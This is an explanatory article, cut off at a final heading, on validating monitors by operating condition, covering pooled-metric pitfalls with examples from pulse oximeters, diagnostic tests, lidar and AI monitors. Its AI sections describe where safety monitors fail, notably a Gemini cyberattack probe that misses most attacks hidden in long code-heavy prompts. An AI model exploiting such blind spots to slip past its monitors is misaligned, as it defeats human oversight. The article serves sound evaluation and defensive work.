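# Stratified validation of monitoring signals: finding errors that depend on a hidden operating condition

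## What do monitoring signal, operating condition and stratified validation mean?

Stratified validation tests a monitor by sorting the test cases into groups according to the circumstances in which the monitor worked, then measuring its error in each group separately. Ordinary validation gives one error figure for all the cases together. A monitor estimates something that is impossible or expensive to observe directly. For example, a fingertip clip estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood from the light passing through the finger, and a classifier running alongside a chatbot estimates whether a user wants help with a crime. People act on these estimates, so it matters whether the errors are spread evenly across all cases or fall almost entirely on one kind of case.

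*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of the second sort. The team, at Google DeepMind, wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among users' prompts to Gemini, Google's language model. They used activation probes, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a text. One of these was an attention probe, which gives some parts of a prompt more weight than others. Its overall test error was 3.53 percent, slightly lower than the 3.71 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model instructed to do the same job. The probe missed 9.98 percent of short attacks, those under 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and 87.88 percent of attacks inside very long prompts, which consisted mostly of program code.

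The 3.53 is a correctly calculated weighted average over nine test sets. The team gave false alarms on everyday prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because they wanted the monitor almost never to flag an ordinary user. By that measure the attention probe did very well. It flagged none of the harmless long prompts, but it hardly ever responded to long prompts at all, so it also missed almost all the long attacks. The team had trained the probe and set its cut-off without any long prompts, so this failure could appear only when they tested long attacks separately.

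### Signals, reference standards and kinds of error

A monitoring signal is a reading or score that people use to infer a state they do not observe directly. To test how good the inference is, evaluators need to compare the signal with a reference standard, which is a trusted measurement or label. For the fingertip clip, the reference standard is a laboratory analyser's measurement of arterial blood. For the short attacks in the Gemini tests, it was the judgement of cybersecurity experts.

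Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, a series that teaches doctors to read research, set two conditions on the comparison. Whoever interprets the signal should not know the reference result, and whoever interprets the reference check should not know the signal. The signal also should not affect which cases get the reference check. Their example is PIOPED, a study of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). The signal was a lung scan that doctors reported in four grades, and the reference standard was an angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels. Only 69 percent of patients with low-grade scans had an angiogram, compared with 92 percent of the others. The investigators therefore took 150 patients with low-grade scans but no usable angiogram, left them untreated and followed them for a year. None showed any sign of an embolism, so the investigators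 counted them as free of the disease. That gave the following counts.

| Scan result | Embolism present | Embolism absent |
|---|---|---|
| High probability | 102 | 14 |
| Intermediate probability | 105 | 217 |
| Low probability | 39 | 273 |
| Normal or near normal | 5 | 126 |
| Total | 251 | 630 |

To turn a graded signal into a decision, someone must pick a threshold, the score above which the monitor raises a flag. Suppose the hospital treats only "high probability" as a flag. It would miss 149 of the 251 patients with an embolism, a miss rate of 59 percent, and wrongly flag 14 of the 630 without one, a false alarm rate of 2 percent. If "intermediate" also counts as a flag, the same scans give a miss rate of 18 percent and a false alarm rate of 37 percent. The miss rate is a share of the true events, and the false alarm rate is a share of the harmless cases. Medical papers usually report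 sensitivity (one minus the miss rate) and specificity (one minus the false alarm rate) instead.

The AUC (area under the curve) describes the signal without using a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counted as half. The AUC for the table is about 0.81, where guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. It is useful for comparing signals, but it does not give the miss rate at the threshold the hospital uses.

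When the signal is a measurement on a scale, evaluators also compute its bias, the average signed difference between signal and reference. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five models of fingertip clip, or pulse oximeter, on 903 patients in English intensive care units. At the same true oxygen level, the clips read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. Despite this small difference, when readings of 94 percent or less were flagged, every model's miss rate for low oxygen was at least twice as high for patients with dark skin, because many patients are close to the threshold and a one-point difference can change whether they are flagged. Bias can also hide errors because those in opposite directions cancel. All five models read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it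 was high, so the average over both ranges could look small.

### Operating conditions and what makes one hidden

An operating condition is a circumstance of the monitor's use that may change its error, such as temperature, prompt length or a patient's skin colour. It is distinct from the state the monitor is meant to detect. A group, or stratum, is the set of validation cases that share one value or range of the condition. Some conditions already have categories, such as whether a patient attends a screening programme or a specialist clinic. Others lie on a scale, and the evaluator has to decide where to divide it. Martin and colleagues measured skin colour with a spectrophotometer, which records reflected light, and expressed it as an angle. They used conventional bands of that angle to describe their patients but the full scale in their statistical models, so their estimates did not depend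 on where the bands began and ended.

How much evaluators know about a condition varies a lot. In the best case, they record the condition and report the error for each group, as the Gemini team did with prompt length and Martin and colleagues did with skin colour.

Investigators often record the operating condition but don't report errors separately for each group. According to Martin and colleagues, the international standard for pulse oximeters requires observations from only ten people, relies on one overall accuracy figure and has no requirement on skin tone. A manufacturer could record every volunteer's skin tone and still publish nothing about it. Sometimes the condition is recorded, but a group has too few people to analyse. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* (Martin, Johns and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study by Pilcher and colleagues of 400 hospital patients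 in Australia and New Zealand, which found no inaccuracy due to skin tone. The investigators had graded everyone's skin, but only one participant was in the dark group, so they could compare only light and medium skin, and their result is not evidence for or against inaccuracy on dark skin.

In the remaining case, nobody recorded the condition. For example, an archive of chest X-rays may have labels for collapsed lungs but not for whether the patient already had a chest drain, a detail that turned out to affect an automated detector's results.

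Only a condition of this last kind is strictly hidden, meaning that the monitor does not report it and the validation data do not label it. When the label exists but the evaluator ignored it, someone who reads only the overall figure still cannot see the condition's effect. The evaluator can easily fix this by regrouping the existing data, provided that each group holds enough cases. When the condition is hidden, someone must first suspect that it exists and then obtain the label. How difficult that is depends on what the evaluator kept. An evaluator who stored the prompts can count their tokens years later, but probably cannot recover the skin tone of a patient who has gone home.

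### Noise, drift and a changed mix

A condition-dependent error is one whose size or direction differs between groups. Three other things can look like one in a record of a monitor's mistakes.

Random noise is the variation that remains between readings when every circumstance stays the same. Two readings taken from one finger a minute apart will differ a little, and the average of many such readings approaches a fixed value. If that value is wrong on dark skin, taking more readings will not correct it. Noise can also be larger in one group than in another. This is also a condition-dependent error, but it affects the spread of the readings, not their average.

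Drift is change over time. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies on monitoring machine-learning systems, distinguishes drift in the inputs, drift in the model's predictions and "concept drift", a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer. Concept drift usually degrades performance, while the other two may be benign. A condition-dependent error requires no change over time. It is present from the start and appears whenever the condition occurs. Drift and condition-dependent error are easy to confuse when the condition is seasonal. A sensor that reads high in the cold will seem to drift every autumn, and if a technician recalibrates it in January, its readings will be wrong in July.

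The mix is the share of cases that falls in each group, and it often differs between validation and use. When it shifts, the overall error can change even if the error within every group stays the same. With the same threshold, the Gemini attention probe would miss about 14 percent of attacks if one in twenty were long and the rest short, but about 49 percent if half were long. If a monitor's error is equal in all groups, a shift in the mix doesn't change its overall error, so an engineer can't judge whether there is a problem just from an alert that the inputs have changed. A monitor can also fail in a small region of its inputs while the global metrics stay the same, as Leest and colleagues note, and only an analysis by subgroup will find the failure.

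### From the spectrum effect to hidden stratification

This problem arose in medicine long before it arose in machine learning. Early theorists of diagnosis thought that a test's sensitivity and specificity for a given disease were fixed. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* attributes this view to Ledley and Lusted, who held that both figures depend on how the disease works in the body, not on the population tested. If they were right, one good study would establish a test's accuracy for every population.

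Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why so many tests that had looked promising proved worthless. They reviewed a series of investigations and blamed a lack of independence between signal and reference, and study populations with too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. The narrow range made the tests look better than they were. The standard example is carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein in the blood. In Jaeschke and colleagues' account, researchers found raised levels in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum and much lower levels in healthy people, and some suggested using the test for screening. When later studies included earlier cancers and patients with other bowel disorders, the test was much less accurate, and doctors stopped using it for diagnosis.

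Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain the mechanism. Most diseases come in degrees, every test has some error, and tests mainly misclassify people near the cut-off. A test will therefore make more mistakes in a population with many borderline cases than in one that divides cleanly into the very ill and the well. In their simulations, 20 percent of people were diseased in both populations, but the test missed 15 percent of cases when the underlying trait followed a single bell curve and 2 percent when it formed two separate clumps. They also give the hypothetical example of a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. A positive result would mean a 78 percent chance of infection based on accuracy figures from a hospital study that compared clear cases with unrelated patients, but a 50 percent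 chance based on figures from the general population. That difference might well change a decision about antibiotics. It is less clear how common the effect is in practice. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, and in about a third of them accuracy varied significantly with the frequency of the disease.

Data on the cervical smear test show how large the difference can be. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reanalysed results from 1,781 French women who had all also had the reference examination. Among women who came for routine screening, the smear missed 30 percent of lesions and gave false alarms in 6 percent of healthy women. Among women referred after an earlier abnormal smear, it missed 7 percent and gave false alarms in 40 percent. Part of this gap may have arisen because the pathologists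 knew each woman's history. When other pathologists read the same slides without the history, the gap narrowed. The miss rates were 25 percent in the screening group and 11 percent in the referred group, and the false alarm rates were 8 and 23 percent. The second reading also used two independent pathologists and an expert to break ties, so withholding the history was not the only change.

The terms in this literature are unsettled. Many authors call any such variation "spectrum bias". Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect", because tests naturally vary between subgroups and this need not mean that a study was badly done. Elie and Coste use both terms, but keep "bias" for cases where the subgroup also changes how much a given result should shift the doctor's estimate of disease. The smear, on its ordinary reading, met this definition of bias because a positive result multiplied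 the odds of a lesion by about 12 in the screening group and by 2.3 in the referral group.

Nearly all this work starts from recorded attributes, such as age, sex, severity or type of clinic. It is harder when the data contain subsets of cases that nobody has recognised, such as the X-rays with and without a chest drain. In machine learning, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

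## How can a good overall score hide a failure in one condition?

An overall score can hide a failure in one group because it combines results from all groups. This happens in four ways. A small failing group may change the average too little for anyone to notice (dilution), or errors in opposite directions may cancel. A monitor may have a high AUC because its scores separate the groups, even if they don't separate events from harmless cases within any group. And a condition may push a whole group's scores below a fixed threshold without changing their order. A metric that reveals one of these problems can miss another.

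### Dilution

Suppose an evaluator tests a monitor on 1,000 true events. The monitor misses 19 of the 950 that happened under ordinary conditions (2 percent) and 40 of the 50 that happened under a rare condition (80 percent). Its pooled miss rate, calculated over all 1,000 events, is 5.9 percent. You can't tell from this rate alone that the rare condition accounts for about two-thirds of the misses but only 5 percent of the events.

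The general formula is

pooled miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

where m is the miss rate in a group and w is that group's share of the true events. Here it gives 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 80 = 5.9. If the rare condition grows to 30 percent of events once the monitor is in use, the same formula gives 0.70 × 2 + 0.30 × 80 = 25.4 percent.

The formula also sets an upper limit on a hidden group's miss rate. No term in the sum is negative, so a group's miss rate can't be higher than the pooled rate divided by the group's share of events. With a pooled rate of 5.9 percent, a group holding 20 percent of the events has a miss rate of at most 29.5 percent. If a group holds only 5 percent of the events, all of its events could be missed, and the same is true of any group whose share is smaller than the pooled miss rate.

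The weights are easy to get wrong. For the miss rate they are each condition's share of the true events, and for the false alarm rate they are its share of the harmless cases. These shares can differ a lot, as in Elie and Coste's data on the cervical smear. Women who came for routine screening made up 74 percent of the sample but had only 70 of the 355 lesions. The pooled miss rate is therefore about 11.5 percent, much closer to the 7 percent rate among referred women than to the 30 percent rate among screened women. The pooled false alarm rate is about 10 percent, much closer to the 6 percent rate among screened women than to the 40 percent rate among referred women, because screened women supplied most of the healthy cases. Someone who read only the pooled figures would expect few misses and few false alarms, but neither group had both.

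Elie and Coste also tested each woman for human papillomavirus, the virus that causes cervical cancer. The smear missed 5 percent of lesions in women who tested positive and 36 percent in women who tested negative. The pooled miss rate of about 11.5 percent also hides this difference, because 282 of the 355 lesions were in women who tested positive.

Engineers use the formula in safety arguments for automated driving. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for the part of a self-driving car that recognises objects, uses the law of total probability to split the misperception rate by condition. For each condition, developers have to support claims about how often it occurs and how often the system misperceives under it. How often a condition occurs depends on the situation. Rain that spoils visibility is more likely when the road is slippery, so an engineer who wants the error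 rate on slippery roads can't use weather frequencies from all driving.

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) apply the same reasoning to lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They conclude that a monitor that meets the limit in every condition also meets it under any mix of conditions, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged.

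This guarantee requires each case to belong to exactly one condition, which fails for distance, for example, because one lidar frame can show both near and far cars. It also requires the cases within each condition to resemble those in the validation data. The spectrum effect is a failure of this second requirement. In the hypothetical infection test that Usher-Smith and colleagues describe, the miss rate was 3 percent in the hospital study and 28 percent in the general population. Reweighting the 3 percent for a new mix of clinics would give a precise but wrong answer, because the infected patients differed between the two settings.

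Evaluators who don't know what the mix of conditions in use will be can still check how much the score depends on it. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (2026) proposes weighting test cases by their predicted subtype, so that the score depends less on the mix that happens to be in the test set. If the weighted and unweighted scores differ, evaluators should not use the unweighted score alone to decide whether to deploy. In the example of the 1,000 events, giving the two groups equal weight would raise the miss rate from 5.9 to 41 percent, a large enough difference that the evaluator should examine the groups. This method helps only if the subtypes can be predicted from the data.

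### Cancellation

A miss rate can't be negative, so a bad group always raises the pooled rate. Bias can be positive or negative, so opposite biases in two groups can cancel in the average. Suppose a temperature sensor in a vaccine refrigerator reads 2 degrees too high in dry air and 2 degrees too low in humid air. If half the validation readings come from each condition, the average error is (2 − 2) / 2 = 0, and the sensor appears perfectly calibrated.

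Root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, does better here because positive and negative errors both add to it. Within a group, the mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the spread, where the spread is the standard deviation of the errors. If the refrigerator sensor has a spread of 1 degree, its mean squared error is 4 + 1 = 5 in both kinds of air, and its RMSE is √5, or 2.24 degrees. Without the bias, the RMSE would be 1 degree.

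The evaluator now knows that the errors are large but not what kind they are, because three quite different sensors have the same pooled figures.

| Sensor | Dry air | Humid air | Pooled bias | Pooled RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bias +2, spread 1 | bias −2, spread 1 | 0 | 2.24 |
| B | bias 0, spread 2.24 | bias 0, spread 2.24 | 0 | 2.24 |
| C | bias 0, spread 1 | bias 0, spread 3 | 0 | 2.24 |

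Suppose the alarm should sound above 8 degrees and the refrigerator is actually at 9. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single reading from sensor A fails to trigger the alarm 84 percent of the time in humid air and about 0.1 percent of the time in dry air. Sensor B fails 33 percent of the time in both conditions. Sensor C fails 37 percent of the time in humid air and 16 percent in dry air. An engineer could fix sensor A by measuring the humidity and correcting for it, which would reduce its RMSE to 1 degree. The same correction would not help sensor B, but averaging several readings would.

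RMSE can also dilute a failure that affects only a small group. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) shows that the overall Brier score, the average squared error of predicted probabilities, is the average of the group scores weighted by group size. The same holds for any mean squared error, and RMSE is its square root. Suppose a sensor's random error has a standard deviation of 1 degree, and its readings are on average correct in 95 percent of cases and 4 degrees too high in the other 5 percent. Its RMSE is √(1 + 0.05 × 16), or 1.34 degrees. Squaring gives the large errors extra weight, but this RMSE still looks like that of a slightly noisy sensor.

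Calibration can make errors from different conditions cancel. Suppose a sensor is exact in 90 percent of cases and reads 5 degrees too high in a rare condition that makes up the other 10 percent. Its average error is 0.5 degrees, so an engineer subtracts 0.5 from every reading. The average error is now zero, but the sensor still reads 4.5 degrees too high in the rare condition and now reads 0.5 degrees too low in the ordinary one. A constant offset chosen to make the average error zero will always do so on the data used to choose it, so that result is no evidence that the groups are free of bias. If the rare condition later makes up 30 percent of cases, the average error will rise to +1 degree, which will look like drift.

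Errors can also cancel within a group. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which discusses using AI models as stand-ins for research participants, warns that a model might reproduce a minority group's average answer while removing the disagreement within the group. An evaluator who grouped the participants correctly but compared only averages would miss this error.

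### Separation between groups

A pooled AUC compares every true event with every harmless case, and in many of these pairs the two come from different groups. The monitor can rank such a pair correctly just because the event's group tends to score higher.

Sudjianto and Liu write the pooled AUC as a weighted sum over all combinations of groups:

pooled AUC = sum over all i and j of pᵢ × nⱼ × Aᵢⱼ

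Here pᵢ is the share of events that fall in group i, and nⱼ is the share of harmless cases that fall in group j. Aᵢⱼ is the probability that a random event from group i scores higher than a random harmless case from group j. When i and j are the same group, Aᵢⱼ is the ordinary AUC within that group. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) calls the cross-group version xAUC, a term from earlier work by Kallus and Zhou. The formula holds because every pair of an event and a harmless case belongs to exactly one combination of groups.

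Sudjianto and Liu use six cases to illustrate how a good overall score can hide a failure in one group. Group 1 has two events, scored 0.9 and 0.8, and a harmless case scored 0.4. Group 2 has an event scored 0.6 and two harmless cases scored 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each event with each harmless case gives nine pairs. The event scores higher in eight of them, so the pooled AUC is 0.889. Within group 2, however, the event scores higher than only one of the two harmless cases, so that group's AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

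The effect can be much stronger. Suppose a monitor gives high scores to every case in one group and low scores to every case in another, and that within each group the scores are unrelated to whether a case is an event. Suppose also that 90 percent of events fall in the high-scoring group and 90 percent of harmless cases in the low-scoring group.

| Event from | Harmless case from | Share of pairs | AUC in these pairs | Contribution |
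|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring group | High-scoring group | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| High-scoring group | Low-scoring group | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Low-scoring group | High-scoring group | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-scoring group | Low-scoring group | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |

The contributions add up to an AUC of 0.90, which most people would call good. With a threshold between the two groups, the monitor flags every case in the high-scoring group and none in the low-scoring group. It therefore misses every event in the low-scoring group and raises a false alarm on every harmless case in the high-scoring group, yet the pooled miss rate and false alarm rate are both only 10 percent. If harmless cases later become evenly divided between the groups, the pooled AUC falls to 0.70.

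*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with these proportions. The paper is about monitors that predict whether an AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps, will fail its current attempt. In the example, one agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that scores each attempt only by its task's failure rate, using nothing from the attempt itself, has a pooled AUC of 0.90 but an AUC of 0.50 within each task.

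On 80,036 recorded attempts, a predictor of this sort had a pooled AUC of 0.945, above the 0.85 to 0.94 that developers often report for real monitors. Another predictor, trained on the first five turns of each attempt, had a pooled AUC of 0.69. Its AUC was only 0.54 when the team compared successful attempts only with failed attempts by the same agent at the same task.

Pairs from the same task have hardly any influence on the pooled AUC. In one of the team's datasets, an agent attempted 500 tasks ten times each. If it had succeeded equally often at every task, 0.2 percent of the pairs would have come from the same task. The actual share was 0.07 percent, because the agent always succeeded or always failed at most of the tasks, and such tasks supply no pairs of one success and one failure. As the data are divided into smaller groups, the pooled AUC depends less on the pairs within each group.

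A pooled AUC of this kind is still useful, because knowing which tasks are hard helps someone decide where to spend computing time. In replays of the recorded attempts, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that allocating effort by task worked better than only stopping attempts that looked likely to fail. Stopping early became worthwhile when the AUC within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, but the early monitors they tested had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.55. The pooled AUC would mislead only someone who used it to decide whether to interrupt an attempt under way.

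Differences between groups can also make a monitor look worse than it is. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that ranks every event above every harmless case in the same group, but gives each group a separate range of scores. If the groups are equally large and half the cases in each are events, the pooled AUC for K groups is ½ + 1/(2K), or 0.67 with three groups and 0.55 with ten, although the AUC within each group is 1. The pooled AUC also depends on the mix in a more complicated way than the miss rate does, because changing a group's share changes its weight among both the events and the harmless cases. When Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty, they found 66 pairs in which one method beat the other on all four tasks but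 lost to it on some mixture of them.

### Shifted scores

In the last mechanism, the monitor ranks cases well in every group, but the threshold is wrong for one group. Suppose the scores of harmless cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the scores of events follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation, and the threshold is 2. The monitor misses the 16 percent of events that score more than one standard deviation below the event mean, and its false alarm rate is 2.3 percent. The difference between the scores of a random event and a random harmless case has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUC is the chance that a standard normal variable is less than 3/√2, which is 0.98.

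Suppose some condition lowers every score by 2. Events now have a mean score of 1 and harmless cases a mean of −2. The gap between them is still 3, so the AUC within the condition is still 0.98. But 84 percent of events now score below the threshold and are missed. False alarms almost stop, which an operator might see as an improvement.

The pooled figures depend on how many cases the condition affects. The table assumes that the condition affects the same share of events as of harmless cases.

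| Share of cases affected | Pooled AUC | Pooled miss rate | Pooled false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 0.97 | 19% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 0.93 | 50% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 0.98 | 84% | under 0.01% |

When the condition affects 5 percent of cases, the pooled AUC falls by only 0.01. The loss comes from pairs of an affected event and an unaffected harmless case. The event scores higher in only 76 percent of these pairs, but they make up less than 5 percent of all pairs. When the condition affects every case, the monitor misses five events in six, but the pooled AUC returns to its original value. This is because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which doesn't change when they all move together.

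The pooled AUC also can't distinguish this shift from a more serious problem. Suppose events in the affected 5 percent of cases get the same scores as ordinary harmless cases, so the monitor is useless there. The pooled AUC is then 0.96, compared with 0.97 for the shift. The miss rates at the threshold don't help much either, since the monitor misses 98 percent of the affected events when it is useless and 84 percent under the shift. Only the AUC within the group separates the two problems, because it is 0.50 when the monitor is useless and 0.98 under the shift. The difference matters because an operator could correct the shift by giving the group its own threshold, but no threshold would fix the more serious problem.

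Patel and Jung found a shift of this kind in real data. They had four neural networks locate cars in lidar recordings and used disagreement between the networks as a signal that a detection was wrong. They rejected detections whose disagreement exceeded a threshold, which they chose on one public dataset, nuScenes, and applied unchanged to another, KITTI. The signal separated wrong detections from correct ones better on KITTI, with an AUC of 0.905 compared with 0.749 on nuScenes. But the threshold let through about 25 percent of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8 percent on nuScenes. Disagreement tended to be lower on KITTI for both correct and wrong detections, so more of the wrong ones fell below the threshold.

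This example shows that AUC can improve while the miss rate gets worse, but not which condition is responsible, because Patel and Jung trained a separate network for each dataset and the sensor and location also changed. Their statistical test of the transfer treated single frames as independent, although neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. When they counted whole recordings instead, they had too few to establish that the threshold failed to meet its error limit on KITTI.

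Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, report similar behaviour in a monitor for language models. They built an activation probe to detect breaches of written rules in 20 areas of regulation, fitted it and its threshold in one area, and tested it in each of the others. The average AUC was 0.952 in the probe's own area and 0.943 elsewhere. With the threshold set to give 5 percent false alarms, the median false alarm rate in the other areas was 7 percent, but the 95th percentile was 26 to 31 percent. Here the shift was in the opposite direction and produced extra false alarms. The shift may not be the whole explanation, because the AUC fell as low as 0.79 for some combinations of areas, which means the ranking had also become worse in those cases.

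### What each aggregate metric can and cannot reveal

| Metric over all cases | What it can reveal | What it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate or false alarm rate | How often the monitor errs at its actual threshold, for the mix in the validation data | Total failure in a small group |
| Bias | An offset that most cases share | Offsets in opposite directions |
| RMSE | Large errors of either sign | Whether the errors are systematic, and which group they are in |
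| AUC | Whether events tend to score higher than harmless cases across the whole set | Whether they do so within a group, and how many the threshold misses |

AUC is the least sensitive of these to how a monitor ranks cases inside a small group. The fraction of all pairs that fall within a group is its share of the events multiplied by its share of the harmless cases. A group with 5 percent of each accounts for only 0.25 percent of pairs. If the AUC within that group fell from 0.98 to 0.50 and the comparisons with other groups stayed the same, the pooled AUC would fall by about 0.001. If the group's miss rate rose from 2 to 80 percent, the pooled miss rate would rise by 3.9 percentage points, which is easy to overlook but does show up in the figures evaluators usually report.

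AUC also doesn't depend on how common the events are. When Patel and Jung applied a threshold set in clear weather to rain, the AUC of their second signal, which was based on the networks' confidence, went from 0.844 to 0.856, and the scores hardly shifted. But wrong detections were more common in rain and were spread differently over the frames. Among the detections the car would have acted on, the average share that were wrong rose from 9 to 17 percent.

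Averaging the AUCs of the separate groups removes the comparisons between groups, and Movahhedrad and colleagues consider this average the appropriate figure when people use the scores only to rank cases within a group. But one failing group among twenty will barely lower it, and it doesn't measure error rates at a given threshold. To detect all four problems in a monitor that raises flags, an evaluator needs each group's AUC and its miss and false alarm rates at the threshold the monitor will use. For a monitor that reports a measurement, the evaluator needs the bias and spread in each group.

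## What has grouping by condition revealed about physical sensors?

Grouping has shown that some widely used sensors fail mainly in one condition, sometimes the one where people need them most. Pulse oximeters miss low oxygen more often in patients with dark skin. Automatic brakes prevent about a quarter of pedestrian crashes overall but showed no measurable benefit at night on roads without streetlights. The evidence is strongest for the oximeter because investigators have measured skin tone itself alongside thousands of paired readings.

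### How a pulse oximeter turns light into a reading

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs less red light when it holds oxygen. A pulse oximeter shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the fingertip and measures how much of each comes out. Each heartbeat pushes more arterial blood into the finger, so the transmitted light dips. Skin, bone and the blood in the veins absorb a roughly constant amount of light, so the size of the dip depends mostly on the arterial blood.

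Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, set out the calculation. The device divides the dip in red light by the average red light, does the same for infrared, and takes the ratio of the two:

R = (ΔT_red / T_red) / (ΔT_IR / T_IR)

Here ΔT is the change in transmitted light over one pulse, and T is the average over many pulses. A straight line then converts R into a reading:

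reading = C₁ − C₂ × R

Manufacturers find the constants C₁ and C₂ by experiment. They record R from a group of people while taking arterial blood samples, and choose the line that best fits the blood results. Suppose C₁ is 110 and C₂ is 25. An R of 0.64 then gives a reading of 94 percent, and an R of 0.60 gives 95 percent, so a disturbance of only 0.04 in R moves the reading by one percentage point.

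Dividing by the average light would cancel the effect of skin colour if pigment absorbed all red wavelengths equally. If it blocked half the light at each wavelength, the dip and the average would both halve, and R would stay the same. But the light-emitting diodes in these devices emit a band of wavelengths, typically more than 20 nanometres wide, and melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. The red light that gets through dark skin therefore has a longer average wavelength. At longer red wavelengths, the absorption of haemoglobin with and without oxygen differs less. Benner and colleagues conclude that this lowers R, which makes the device read too high.

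The error also depends on who took part in the calibration. Usually about 85 percent of participants have light skin, so the calibration line fits light skin best. Calibrating mostly on people with dark skin would only move the error, because the device would then read too low on light skin and raise more false alarms. Benner and colleagues would prefer to replace the diodes with lasers or other sources that emit a single wavelength. They estimate that this would cut undetected severe low oxygen by 83 percent in Black patients and 65 percent in White patients. These estimates are much less certain than the explanation of the optics, because they come from extending a straight line through two group averages to skin with no melanin.

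### What the EXAKT study found

Many earlier studies used ethnicity or a colour chart in place of measured skin tone. In the English intensive care study, called EXAKT, Martin and colleagues measured it with a spectrophotometer, taking four readings from the back of each patient's hand. The instrument gives a lightness value, L*, and a yellowness value, b*, from which the team calculated an angle:

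skin tone angle = arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

For example, with a yellowness of 15, a lightness of 65 gives an angle of 45 degrees and a lightness of 35 gives −45 degrees. These are close to the angles for the typical light-skinned and dark-skinned patients the team compared, which were 46 and −44 degrees.

The patients were on ventilators in 24 hospital units, and staff were already taking arterial blood from them. Staff put two of the five oximeter models on fingers of the same hand, recorded the readings once they settled, and immediately drew the blood sample. Doctors based treatment on a separate bedside oximeter, so the study readings could not influence it. The 903 patients gave 5,656 blood samples and 11,018 pairs of readings. The team deliberately recruited more patients with darker skin than a random sample would contain, and 150 were in the darkest band. The Australian and New Zealand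 study that found no effect of skin tone had only one participant in that band.

The team estimated how each model's reading varied with skin tone when the true oxygen level and haemoglobin concentration stayed the same, which gave the difference of 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points between dark and light skin. They then counted how often each model missed low oxygen, defined as a true level of 92 percent or less. One of their thresholds was a reading of 94 percent, at which the health service told patients using these devices at home to seek medical help. With that threshold, the five models' miss rates ranged from 1.2 to 26.9 percent for light skin and from 7.6 to 62.2 percent for dark skin. False alarms became less common as skin got darker.

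One model had the highest miss rates on both light and dark skin, 26.9 and 62.2 percent. A patient with dark skin who relied on it at home would get a reassuring reading more than six times in ten when their oxygen was low. The gap between its two miss rates, 35.3 percentage points, was the largest of any model, but their ratio, 2.3, was the smallest. Another model's miss rate was 7.1 times as high on dark skin as on light, but the gap was much smaller. A comparison based only on ratios would therefore rank the model with the highest miss rates and the largest gap as the fairest.

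The AUC tended to be lower for darker skin too. A uniform upward shift in the readings would not lower the AUC, so the readings probably also ranked dark-skinned patients less accurately by oxygen level. A separate threshold for dark skin would then correct only part of the problem. This evidence is weaker because the AUC model, unlike the team's other models, did not adjust for the true oxygen level. If fewer of the dark-skinned patients had clearly normal or clearly low oxygen, their AUC would be lower even with a device that worked equally well on everyone.

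It is unclear how well the exact figures apply to people at home, because critically ill patients often have poor blood flow in their fingers, which makes the effect of skin tone worse. The five models were also cheap fingertip devices, not the oximeters that hospitals use. Martin and colleagues cite a small study of one hospital model, with 350 paired readings from 12 critically ill adults, in which the device also read considerably too high on dark skin. They also cite a laboratory study of 11 fingertip models, nine of which performed worse on the participants with the darkest skin. The effect therefore goes in the same direction in quite different settings, though its size varies between devices.

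### Why one point near the threshold matters so much

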